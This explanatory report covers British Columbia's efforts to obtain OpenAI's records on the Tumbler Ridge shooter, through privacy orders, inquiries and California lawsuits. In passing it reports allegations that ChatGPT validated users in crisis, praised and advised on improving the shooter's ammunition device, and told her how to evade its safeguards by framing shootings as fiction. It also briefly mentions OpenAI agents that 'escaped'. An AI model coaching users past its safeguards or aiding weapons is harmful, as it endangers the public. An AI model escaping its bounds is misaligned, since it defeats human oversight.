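Reports should go to a specific office that is staffed at night, such as an RCMP operations centre. For British Columbia, the agreement should also require OpenAI to tell the province's director of policing when it has made a report, without sharing the user's messages. The trigger for a report should be an event that leaves a record, such as a reviewer marking a threat as credible, because "when appropriate" would leave the decision to the company's executives. A deadline of 24 hours after that event would be reasonable, with immediate notice if an attack seemed imminent.

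An outside auditor should read a sample of the cases the company did not report as well as those it did, because counting referrals can't reveal a missed threat. The shooter's account would not have appeared in any referral total OpenAI published for 2025. The auditor could give the province its conclusions without identifying users, which would answer most of the privacy objections.

The penalty is the hardest term to obtain, but if OpenAI agreed to pay a reasonable fixed sum for each missed report and accepted the authority of California's courts, British Columbia could sue there for an ordinary debt instead of asking an American judge to collect a provincial fine. OpenAI would have little reason to sign unless the province had something to offer or withhold, such as a large purchase. The province should settle these terms before it commits to the purchase or drops a bill the company opposes.

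## 2023 to October 2026: regulators' orders to produce documents, and OpenAI's challenge

OpenAI's promises to federal ministers and Premier Eby gave British Columbia no right to see any document. The province's privacy commissioner, Michael Harvey, can order a company to produce documents, and in September 2026 his office used that power to find out what OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. OpenAI challenged the order in court. In spring 2026, Harvey's office and three other regulators had finished a three-year investigation of ChatGPT. OpenAI had given them a great deal of information while disputing their authority to ask for it.

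### Three years of questions about ChatGPT

In April 2023 the federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation after someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. The next month BC OIPC (2023) announced that the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta would join, each applying their own law. They published their findings on 6 May 2026.

The investigators got most of their evidence from OpenAI. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the company's lawyers sent long written answers, and investigators interviewed several employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau, Quebec, and online. They also tested ChatGPT in a federal laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They then sent OpenAI their preliminary findings and met the company several times to discuss them.

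The regulators do not list a production order among their methods, so OpenAI seems to have cooperated without one. It would have known that they could compel it. Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), for example, lets the federal commissioner summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand records, as a superior court can.

The investigators asked OpenAI for any internal report on how accurate ChatGPT was when it gave information about people. OpenAI referred them to an outside study of how often chatbots invented facts while summarising a document, which is a different task. When the investigators asked again, OpenAI confirmed that it had never assessed this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the two models they were examining. It later began publishing results for other models, which averaged 41% accuracy on one set of questions about people when they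 could not search the web.

The investigators also learned how long OpenAI kept conversations. The company said it would delete a user's conversations within 30 days after the user deleted their account, with a few exceptions for purposes such as fraud prevention and legal needs. It kept conversations used for training for up to three years, after filtering out personal identifiers and separating the conversations from users' accounts. The regulators wanted this information to protect privacy, but police could also use it to judge how quickly they need a preservation order.

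In their report, the investigators noted two gaps in the evidence OpenAI gave them. OpenAI claimed to review periodically whether it still needed its training data, but supplied no internal policy to prove it. It may also refuse to remove a public figure's details from ChatGPT's answers, but the investigators lacked the evidence to assess how it decides who counts as a public figure.

By the time the regulators published their findings, OpenAI had retired the models they had investigated, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The investigation still did some good, because OpenAI changed several practices while it was under way. For example, it built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data. But the investigation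 took three years, which would be far too long for one into a continuing danger to life.

### OpenAI's objections to the regulators' authority

OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law did not cover anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because until then it had no office or employees in Canada. The regulators replied that the company had already used Canadians' personal information to build the product, and was still keeping and using it. OpenAI also argued that the privacy acts do not apply to answers people use for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects the individuals, not a company that runs the service as a business.

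OpenAI also raised an objection that applied only to British Columbia and could matter again in the Tumbler Ridge case. The province's privacy act does not apply to a use of personal information if the federal act does, so OpenAI argued that the federal and British Columbia commissioners could not both have authority over the matter. The regulators pointed to a 2004 federal order that exempts organisations from the federal act for what they do with personal information inside British Columbia. They argued that a company operating both inside the province and across its borders must therefore answer to both commissioners.

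It is hard to say where a ChatGPT conversation takes place, because the user may be typing in Tumbler Ridge while computers in the United States produce the reply. If a court decided that the whole exchange crossed the border, the federal act might be the only one that applies, and the federal commissioner cannot order a company to change its practices. The *Clearview* ruling would make it hard for British Columbia's judges to reach that result.

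Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was not surprised that the commissioners rejected OpenAI's arguments. She was disappointed that companies so regularly question the reach of Canadian privacy law.

### One investigation, different results

All four regulators found that OpenAI had originally broken their laws, but disagreed about whether it had since corrected the violations. The table also gives the largest fine each law allows for disobeying or obstructing the regulator.

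| Regulator | Outcome in May 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Resolved, provided OpenAI keeps its commitments | $100,000 |
| British Columbia | Unresolved | $100,000 |
| Alberta | Unresolved | $100,000 |
| Quebec | Unresolved on consent and data retention; three other issues conditionally resolved | $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

The main disagreement was about consent. More than 99% of the information OpenAI used in the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, and most users of those sites had never heard of information being used this way. The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI's new safeguards and greater public awareness of AI had largely dealt with the problem. The British Columbia and Alberta acts are more specific about consent. According to Alberta OIPC's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into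 OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), those two provinces' commissioners concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for this data and could not obtain it. Quebec's regulator also wanted OpenAI to stop using people's chats for training unless they had opted in.

British Columbia and Alberta could have issued binding orders after these findings, but chose to join the recommendations and monitor OpenAI's progress. They may have thought the trouble an order would cause outweighed its benefits. If the models depend on data that OpenAI could never lawfully use, obeying an order to stop using it might mean withdrawing ChatGPT from the province, and the company would certainly have gone to court first. Scassa thought the federal commissioner's negotiated settlement had probably avoided litigation.

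As part of that settlement, OpenAI agreed to send all four regulators quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it had met its commitments. The deadline for the last commitment was six months after publication, in early November 2026, so the reporting may not continue for long. The reports cover matters such as how users can download their data and how OpenAI stores old training data, but not threats of violence or calls to the police.

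Even so, this is more than OpenAI promised Eby. The company disagreed with most of the regulators' findings but still agreed to follow a fixed schedule, provide evidence and include a provincial office among the recipients. British Columbia could reasonably ask OpenAI to accept the same arrangement for its referrals to police.

### The order about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

OpenAI was less cooperative when the British Columbia office asked about the shooter. The Canadian Press reported that the office wrote to the company in February 2026, after the media linked ChatGPT to the killings, to ask about its "policies, practices, and the specific interactions that its applications had" with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June, and in September it ordered the company to produce the information.

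OpenAI then asked the British Columbia Supreme Court for judicial review. The office announced the challenge on 27 October (BC OIPC, *Newsroom*). Eight months after the first request, the office still did not have the documents it wanted.

The February request probably had no legal force, because the commissioner can compel evidence only during an investigation or similar proceeding. Opening an investigation immediately might have saved four months. But the commissioner can start one on his own initiative only if he has reasonable grounds to believe that a company is breaking the privacy act. OpenAI's silence about a dangerous user was not enough, because the act allowed the company to warn police but did not require it to. The office needed some reason to suspect that OpenAI had misused personal information.

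The Canadian Press did not report the grounds of the challenge or a hearing date, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to its request for comment. The company could repeat its argument that the federal act applies instead of the provincial one, or argue that the order goes beyond privacy or that some of the documents contain legal advice. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Alberta's commissioner could not force a university to hand over records protected by solicitor-client privilege. That privilege could matter a lot here, because OpenAI's legal department was involved in its safety work and its lawyers have presumably written a lot about the shooting since February. The privilege would not justify withholding the shooter's own messages.

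The commissioner might answer that the challenge is premature, because Canadian courts generally prefer to let a regulator finish before they review its work. But OpenAI could not take back documents it had handed over, which is a fair argument for hearing the case now.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was telling a California court that the lawsuits over the shooting belonged in Canada, MLex reported. Its challenge to the regulator in British Columbia makes it harder to argue that the families would easily get the evidence they need there. The two positions are still consistent, because a company can believe that the province's courts are the right place for a lawsuit and that one of its regulators has exceeded its powers.

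### How long a challenge can take

British Columbia's privacy act gives an organisation 30 days to obey a commissioner's order, and suspends the order if the organisation files for judicial review within that time. If this rule covers production orders made during an investigation, OpenAI can withhold the documents until a court decides otherwise. Under California's robotaxi rules, by contrast, Cruise's permits would have stayed suspended while it waited for a hearing.

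OpenAI could wait a long time for a ruling. In August 2026, BC OIPC's *Judicial reviews*, a public register, listed nine challenges to orders and decisions from 2025 and 2026, and eight had no court date. Clearview's challenge to its December 2021 order had a hearing set for September 2023, and the first ruling came in December 2024, three years after the order. At the same pace, OpenAI would get its first ruling in late 2029. The court could well rule faster this time, because a dispute about producing documents should be narrower than the one over Clearview's whole business.

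If the case reaches a ruling, the commissioner's record is encouraging. Since 2007, organisations have challenged eight of the office's numbered private-sector orders in the register. Courts upheld four, including the one against Clearview, and set aside one. The organisations dropped the other three challenges. Another of the upheld orders was against Canada's main federal political parties, which had argued that a provincial privacy law could not govern them. But eight cases are too few to predict the next one, and most of those orders came at the end of a dispute rather than during an investigation.

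The dispute over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT may also become unnecessary. In early December a California judge ordered them made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Once they are public, the commissioner would need the order mainly to get information about OpenAI's policies and practices, which is also more likely than the conversations to help prevent another attack.

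### Powers and fines

The commissioner's powers come from British Columbia's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2003). During an investigation, he may require people to answer questions on oath and to produce documents, including those containing personal information. If a company refuses, he can ask the provincial Supreme Court to order it to comply. A company that disobeys the court may be held in contempt.

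It is also an offence to disobey, obstruct or knowingly mislead the commissioner, but the maximum fine of $100,000 is trivial for a large AI developer. OpenAI could easily spend more than that on its legal challenge to the order. A company that cared only about money would pay the fine and withhold the documents if they might help the families win damages for eight deaths.

Quebec's law makes that calculation much less attractive. The province's regulator can formally demand documents from anyone, even those the privacy act doesn't cover, to check that an organisation is obeying the law. A company that ignores such a demand can face the same maximum fine as one that commits a serious privacy violation. For a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, which is less than OpenAI's, the maximum would be $400 million, or 4,000 times British Columbia's.

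A court would probably impose far less than the maximum fine, and Quebec would have the usual trouble collecting it abroad. But a higher maximum gives the company's lawyers a better argument for cooperating. An executive can dismiss a $100,000 fine but has to tell the board about a possible $400 million one.

British Columbia's legislature could raise its fines without federal approval. In 2021 one of its committees recommended letting the commissioner impose financial penalties directly, and in June 2026 the commissioner again called for modernised laws. Scassa reports that British Columbia and Alberta have been waiting for a federal privacy bill to keep their laws reasonably consistent with it. That is a sensible reason to delay rewriting the rules on consent, but a much weaker reason to keep a fine that a foreign company can ignore.

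### What a privacy regulator may ask

The commissioner can investigate only whether a company has followed privacy law, and much of what British Columbia wants to know about Tumbler Ridge has little to do with privacy. The Canadian Press reported that his office is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its responses and whether that use was appropriate in the circumstances, "including the potential for responses to influence behaviour".

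The privacy act allows a company to use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A chatbot uses what someone has told it about themselves to write its next answer. If a user described her anger at her classmates and the chatbot used those details to encourage her, a regulator could argue that no reasonable person would consider the use appropriate, though this would be an imaginative use of the law.

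OpenAI could answer that this is a matter of product safety, not privacy. It could argue that otherwise any harmful answer to a user would be a privacy violation, and the commissioner would end up regulating everything a chatbot writes. The joint report gives this objection some support. It says ChatGPT had exposed people to harms "beyond privacy" that the four regulators have no mandate to address. It also accepts that limits on ChatGPT's answers may affect freedom of expression.

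The commissioner has a stronger claim to the messages than to some of the internal records. A conversation with an identifiable person is personal information on any ordinary reading. OpenAI's policy for reviewing such conversations is also relevant because it governs who reads them and what the company does with them. An e-mail about whether calling the police would damage OpenAI's reputation might matter to the families without showing that the company misused anyone's data.

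A wider demand would therefore need another law. If British Columbia created a duty to report credible threats, it could give an inspector the power to see records of cases a company had reviewed but not reported. The inspector would not have to show that the records related to privacy.

### What the regulator may pass on

Even if OpenAI hands over everything, the provincial government might not see it. The privacy act generally forbids the commissioner and his staff from disclosing what they learn in their work. They may disclose what an investigation requires, or what they need to explain their findings in a report. They may also give the attorney general information about a suspected offence and share information with other privacy regulators under an agreement.

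None of these exceptions was designed to help the province with a lawsuit. Attorney General Niki Sharma says OpenAI refused to give her government the shooter's chat history. She could not simply have obtained the commissioner's copy, if he had one. What a witness tells the commissioner is also generally inadmissible in court, with exceptions such as a prosecution for perjury.

These restrictions protect the commissioner's independence. He investigates the provincial government as well as private companies, and he would not be independent if he collected evidence for the government's lawsuits. A company would also resist questions more if its answers might be used to sue it. Without some protection like this, the joint ChatGPT investigation might not have obtained such long answers from OpenAI's lawyers.

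The public would learn mainly from the commissioner's final report, in which he could explain how OpenAI's review system worked and where it failed, without publishing private messages. The joint report contains hundreds of detailed paragraphs, so confidentiality need not prevent a regulator from publishing useful information. But the commissioner would decide what to include, and he cannot write the report until he has the evidence.

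### Inquests and public inquiries

A coroner's inquest or a public inquiry could examine why OpenAI did not call the police, a question that privacy law mostly leaves out. In a British Columbia inquest, a coroner and a jury hear evidence in public about how someone died. The coroner can summon witnesses and require them to bring documents. The jury can recommend changes to prevent similar deaths, but it cannot find anyone legally responsible, and its recommendations are not binding.

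The provincial cabinet can also set up a public inquiry, with a broader scope and similar powers to compel evidence. Inquiries can be thorough but slow. British Columbia's inquiry into money laundering ran from 2019 to 2022 and heard nearly 200 witnesses. An inquiry into Tumbler Ridge could examine OpenAI along with the police, the health services and the school, to judge how much difference a warning from the company would have made.

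The constitution limits a province's power to investigate the RCMP, because the RCMP is a federal force. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that a Quebec inquiry could not investigate the RCMP's internal management. After a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia in 2020, the federal and provincial governments avoided this limit by setting up a joint inquiry. It reported in March 2023 and examined, among other things, earlier warnings that police had received about the gunman. A joint inquiry would also suit Tumbler Ridge, where police also knew something about the attacker beforehand.

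OpenAI told the California court that the lawsuits there would overlap with "Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices", according to MLex. If the company wants people to consider the failures of police and health services as well as its own, it has a reason to take part in an inquiry. Its investigators could explain what they recommended in June 2025, and the inquiry could compare their account with the internal records.

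British Columbia would have difficulty making witnesses in San Francisco come if they refused, because its summons has no force of its own there. An American judge asked to order the evidence could decide that an inquest is not a "tribunal", because the jury does not settle anybody's legal rights. A public inquiry could face the same objection.

### Civil investigative demands

Most American attorneys general can send a company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or answers, before they file a lawsuit. Canadian provinces largely lack this power. The demand is usually based on consumer protection law, so it can cover a company's safety tests and advertising as well as its handling of personal information. In August 2025, for example, Texas sent such demands to Meta and Character.AI, a California chatbot company, to find out whether they had misleadingly marketed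 chatbots as mental-health tools.

A company that refuses a state attorney general's demand for documents usually faces no immediate penalty. The attorney general first has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company can argue there that the demand is too broad, improper or outside the state's authority. In 2023 Tennessee went to state court over TikTok employees' internal messages, accusing the company of failing to preserve and properly produce evidence. Destroying or hiding documents can be a crime, so it is riskier than openly refusing to provide them.

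A demand for documents may achieve little if the state doesn't go to court to enforce it, as Texas's dispute with Twitter shows. In January 2021, shortly after Twitter banned Donald Trump, Texas demanded the company's internal rules on removing posts. Twitter sued in federal court in California, arguing that the demand was retaliation. The appeals court dismissed the case in 2022 because Texas had not tried to enforce the demand and Twitter did not yet have to obey it. Texas won, but the ruling did not get it any documents.

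Partial answers, like those California says OpenAI gave about its escaped agents, are harder to deal with than a refusal. A company that sends thousands of harmless pages can claim to be cooperating, and the attorney general has to work out what is missing without having seen it.

Companies can also ask the courts to stop a demand that punishes them for their opinions. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking a Texas demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, because it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on Elon Musk's X. In 2026 the US Supreme Court let First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a New Jersey organisation that opposes abortion, challenge a state subpoena for donor information in federal court, because the demand itself could discourage donations.

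AI developers will probably cite *First Choice*, with varying success. A demand for users' conversations could discourage people from speaking freely to a chatbot, much as a demand for donors' names discourages giving. A request for the results of a weapons test seems less likely to discourage anyone's speech. An attorney general can reduce the risk by asking for test results and safety rules first, and requesting conversations only when a particular user's case requires them.

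China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without the Chinese government's approval. DeepSeek might therefore have to break Chinese law to comply with Texas's demand.

In February 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton therefore also demanded that Apple and Google hand over their analyses of DeepSeek's app and any documents DeepSeek had submitted to get it into their stores. Both companies have offices and do a lot of business in Texas, so they could not ignore him as easily as DeepSeek could. They would know what DeepSeek had told them about its data practices, but would not have its internal tests or its users' conversations.

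## April to December 2026: suing OpenAI in California

British Columbia's attorney general cannot serve a civil investigative demand, so the provincial government had to sue OpenAI before it could compel the company to hand anything over. The province filed on 21 September 2026 in the federal court in San Francisco, where victims' families had been suing since April. By November, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December the judge ordered the release of most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. She is not known to have ruled on whether the lawsuits can go ahead.

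### What the families and the province claim

The family of Maya Gebala, who survived the attack, sued in British Columbia first. *Tumbler Ridge victims' families sue OpenAI* (Sagan, 2026) reports that her family and six bereaved families sued in California on 29 April. All seven alleged that OpenAI had been negligent in not telling the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT.

British Columbia announced on 7 July that it had hired lawyers, as CP24 reported in *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says* (2026). Niki Sharma, then the attorney general, said the province was "prepared to take this fight to them". The province planned to keep its case separate from the families' and run it in parallel.

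On 2 September, teachers and students from the school filed 30 more lawsuits. After mediation failed, Eby said the province intended to join the litigation as long as this did not limit the families' access to justice, The Canadian Press reported. The local school district also sued. In June, Florida had become the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers, according to Bond.

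British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The negligence claim rests mainly on the allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leaders refused. Weichel quotes the complaint: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province also alleges that OpenAI promised protections for minors and the public that it did not enforce, and that ChatGPT kept validating users in crisis despite instructions not to.

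The province wants OpenAI to pay for a replacement school, mental health care and other effects of the shooting. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s report. The lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer pointed out in *British Columbia is suing OpenAI* that the province is claiming its own costs, not damages for grief. She called failure to warn a real but difficult legal theory.

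The claim for costs is also difficult. American courts have often refused to let a government recover the ordinary cost of public services, such as policing, from someone whose negligence made them necessary, unless a statute allows it. Since 2009, a British Columbia statute has let the province recover the cost of treating an injured person from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. But the California court would have to agree to apply that statute, and the statute does not cover the cost of a new school.

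Canada's federal government sued tobacco companies in New York over cigarette smuggling, but a US federal appeals court rejected the case in 2001 because ruling for Canada would in effect have meant collecting Canadian taxes. British Columbia avoids most of that problem by claiming damages instead of lost taxes.

For public safety, the court order could matter more than the money. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, the judge could hold it in contempt in San Francisco, where the company has its headquarters.

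### Why the province went to California

Sharma explained that the province was suing in California because OpenAI had made the decision not to report the shooter in the United States. Suing there had other advantages. A San Francisco court has undisputed jurisdiction over a company based in the city, and the province could collect a judgment from OpenAI's American assets without asking a second court to recognise it. Federal law also lets foreign states, defined to include political subdivisions such as provinces, sue Americans in federal court.

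The province had also asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat records, and OpenAI had refused. "We should all be asking them why," Sharma said. Suing gave the province another way to get the records, through discovery, and a chance to question OpenAI's employees under oath.

| | B.C. privacy commissioner's order | Discovery in California |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Records relevant to whether the company obeyed privacy law | Anything relevant to a claim or defence in the lawsuit, if the burden is proportionate and no privilege applies |
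| Timing | Available once the commissioner opens an investigation | Available once the lawsuit is under way, though a judge may pause it while deciding whether to dismiss the case |
| Cost | Mostly the regulator's staff, plus lawyers if the company goes to court | Each side pays its own lawyers and usually the cost of finding its own records |
| Who sees the result | The commissioner's office, then the public through its report | The parties and their lawyers, then the public if someone files the material in court and the judge does not seal it |
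| Pressure on a company that refuses | A fine of up to $100,000, or contempt of a B.C. court | Penalties from a judge in the company's home city, which can include losing the case |

Discovery suits the dispute over June 2025 particularly well. The province could ask for the criteria OpenAI used then, the reviewers' notes on the account and their messages to their superiors. It could then question the reviewers about what they recommended. If OpenAI disobeyed an order to produce the notes, the judge could treat the disputed recommendation as proved.

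But the evidence has to be relevant to the lawsuit, so British Columbia would have trouble getting the results of a weapons test on an unrelated model this way. The province might persuade the judge that other banned accounts show how OpenAI usually applied its rule, but she would probably want the company to remove the users' names. The province could still count the other accounts in British Columbia that OpenAI had not reported.

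The province may also find it hard to use what it learns. Judges in such cases commonly issue a protective order, which bars each side from using the other's confidential documents outside the lawsuit. British Columbia's lawyers could then be allowed to read OpenAI's rule on calling the police but not to show it to the officials drafting a reporting law.

In discovery, OpenAI can also ask the province for records on the shooter's contact with public services and for the government's own assessment of what went wrong. British Columbia can object to some requests, but it has to be ready to hand over some information.

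So far the lawsuits have done more than the commissioner's investigation to get the shooter's messages out of OpenAI. By early November, while the commissioner's order was still under challenge, the messages had been filed with the California court, and the two sides were arguing over who could read them. It isn't public whether OpenAI produced them in discovery or handed them over some other way. British Columbia can't take much of the credit, because the families started five months before the province did.

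### Whether the cases belong in British Columbia

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first lawsuits under forum non conveniens, the doctrine by which a court declines a case because a court elsewhere is clearly better placed to hear it. It had filed dozens of these motions by 18 September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). OpenAI mainly argues that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun laws and schools, which courts there are best placed to answer. It also says the witnesses and records on those subjects are in the province, where a court can more easily compel them. MLex reports that OpenAI called them beyond a California court's subpoena power.

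The families replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could let some of them recover little more than funeral costs. The province does not compensate relatives for grief, and a child usually has no dependants to claim for lost income.

The US Supreme Court made that second reply difficult in 1981. After a small plane crashed in Scotland, representatives of the Scottish passengers who died sued the American manufacturers in the United States because Scottish law was less generous. The Court allowed the case to go to Scotland. It held that less favourable law should carry little weight unless the foreign remedy was so poor that it amounted to no remedy. It also held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less respect than an American's.

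The first reply is stronger. The plaintiffs allege that people made a bad decision in San Francisco, whereas in the Scottish case much of the evidence about the pilot and the flight was in Britain. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California also revived a lawsuit by indigenous Peruvians against Occidental Petroleum, which then had its headquarters in Los Angeles. A trial judge had ruled that the case belonged in Peru. The appeals judges stressed that the company was being sued in its home state and that California had a real interest in how its companies behave.

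British Columbia's own lawsuit weakens OpenAI's position further. OpenAI told the court that British Columbia's interest in the case "far outweighs" California's, but the province has asked for a trial in California. The province and the school district are now parties, so the judge can order them to produce their records without a subpoena. To get testimony from the police and doctors, she could send a formal request to a Canadian court, which can order local witnesses to testify for a foreign case. This takes longer than a subpoena, and a Canadian judge may narrow the request.

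OpenAI is meanwhile fighting the commissioner's order in British Columbia, where it says evidence is easier to compel. The two positions are compatible because a regulator's powers differ from a court's, and because OpenAI's argument in California was mainly about evidence that other people hold, such as police and medical files, whereas the commissioner wants OpenAI's own records. If the families sued in British Columbia, OpenAI would have to list and produce relevant documents like any other defendant, and a judge could strike out its defence if it refused.

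Even so, a move would probably reduce what the plaintiffs learned from inside the company. In British Columbia, each side may normally question one representative of a corporate opponent, for up to seven hours. The American federal rules allow each side ten interviews of up to seven hours each without special permission. The plaintiffs could therefore question several reviewers separately, along with the executives who allegedly overruled them, and compare their accounts.

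A judge who thought the case belonged in British Columbia could rule that way on condition that OpenAI accept the authority of the province's courts, promise to pay any judgment and bring named employees there to testify. If OpenAI readily agreed, it would seem sincere in arguing that British Columbia was more convenient.

The lawsuits over the Bhopal disaster are the best-known precedent for such conditions. A gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in India killed thousands of people in December 1984, and the Indian government sued the American parent company in the United States. In 1986 a judge in New York sent the cases to India on condition that Union Carbide accept American-style discovery there. The next year an appeals court removed that condition because it bound only one side. British Columbia therefore cannot assume it would keep American discovery if the case moved to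 Canada.

### Whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

People in California generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The main exception is for those who have a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI had such a relationship with the shooter.

In an October filing, Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relied on *Tarasoff* (1976), a California case about psychotherapists. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, had told a psychologist that he meant to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

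The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. It accepted that confidentiality matters in therapy, but decided that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Depending on the case, reasonable care could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

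Stacey argued that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI's lawyers answered on 18 November that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists under California law. That is true, but it does not fully answer Stacey, because the court in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and a judge could find that a company has a similar relationship with a user who confides in its product. A judge could also reasonably refuse. Therapists train to assess patients, see a limited number of them and agree to treat each one, while OpenAI has more than a billion users, most of whom never attract human attention.

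The plaintiffs' best reply is that they want a duty only to members of the public endangered by a very small group of users. They allege that two OpenAI employees read this account and judged the threat credible. If they can prove that, OpenAI made the kind of individual assessment a therapist makes, and the size of its user base matters much less.

The plaintiffs may have more trouble showing that the victims were identifiable. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. If the shooter named her old school, the people in it might qualify. If she described shooting strangers in an unnamed place, OpenAI could argue that even a therapist would have had no duty to warn anyone. The messages from before June 2025 are the best evidence on this point, which is one reason the fight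 over them mattered.

The plaintiffs do not need a special relationship if OpenAI itself made the danger worse. Everyone in California has a general duty to take reasonable care, and a maker can also be liable for a defective product. The Canadian Press, summarising a November article in *Mother Jones*, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the shooter had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it. An earlier article said ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. If the logs confirm these accounts, the design claim could be stronger than the claim about the missing telephone call, although the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the answers contributed to the deaths.

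Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases, may also have to decide whose law applies. California's courts compare the interests of the places involved, and British Columbia has an interest in deaths within its borders. Canadian courts have not clearly recognised a duty like the one in *Tarasoff*, so if she applies British Columbia's law, the plaintiffs could lose the benefit of that California precedent even if their case stays in San Francisco.

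### Whether chatbot conversations are protected speech

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech from American governments, shields "conversations with AI chatbots" in the same way as books and video games. A court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using government power, so the protection can apply in a private lawsuit. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the amendment covers violent video games, and judges have usually rejected lawsuits blaming books, films and games for murders their audiences committed.

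A chatbot's answers differ from a book in ways that could matter. ChatGPT wrote its answers for one person after she had told it about herself, while an author writes the same words for every reader without knowing what any of them is planning. But users have a right to receive information, so OpenAI does not have to show that a computer program has free speech rights. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at an early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech, but another trial judge's decision does not bind Corley.

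Even ordinary speech loses protection when it helps someone commit a crime. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to assist criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the plaintiffs would have to rely on what ChatGPT told the shooter and what the company knew about her.

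The defence doesn't apply well to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police. That claim is about how OpenAI's employees handled a warning, and it would be the same if ChatGPT had answered every message with a refusal. OpenAI could argue that a duty to report forces it to speak, but American law already requires banks to report suspicious transactions and doctors to report child abuse.

Corley's decision on these defences will affect what British Columbia can find out, because discovery depends on which claims remain. If she dismisses the failure-to-warn claims and keeps the design claims, the province could still seek safety tests and complaints about ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI would object that its internal debate about the RCMP was no longer relevant. If she keeps only the failure-to-warn claims, that debate would be central and many of the tests would no longer be relevant.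 She could also let the plaintiffs rewrite any claims she finds inadequate.

### The order to release the chat logs

OpenAI and Altman wanted the court to keep all of the shooter's conversations sealed. Federal courts in California start from a strong presumption that the public may read court records, so OpenAI had to justify the secrecy. To seal documents that bear on the substance of a case, a party must usually give compelling reasons backed by specific facts.

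Corley ruled on 3 December that the defendants had not "met their burden". The Canadian Press reported on 5 December that she found their reasons did not outweigh the history of public access and the policies favouring disclosure. She called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the messages.

OpenAI had relied partly on British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley dismissed this as a "vague reference". The requests to seal had been pending for more than a month, and no person or body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the messages. She left open whether the province's privacy law could ever matter in an American court. The argument would have been more serious if OpenAI had identified the relevant section or a relative of the shooter had objected.

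OpenAI also pointed to the RCMP's continuing investigation, potentially a strong reason for secrecy. But the RCMP had not asked Corley to seal anything, and the provincial government opposed sealing. She would not let OpenAI claim a need for secrecy on behalf of authorities that had not claimed it themselves.

The third ground was the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. The act fits e-mail easily because an e-mail provider delivers messages to somebody else. A ChatGPT user writes to the company's own product, so OpenAI looks more like the recipient, and the act lets a recipient consent to disclosure.

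That part of the ruling could help Canadian police as well as the plaintiffs. If the act does not cover ChatGPT, OpenAI can tell the RCMP about a threat directly and quote the messages, without having to go through the FBI in an emergency. But Corley found only that OpenAI had not proved in this case that the act applies. Another judge could disagree, and no appeals court has settled the question, so a cautious company may keep treating chats as covered.

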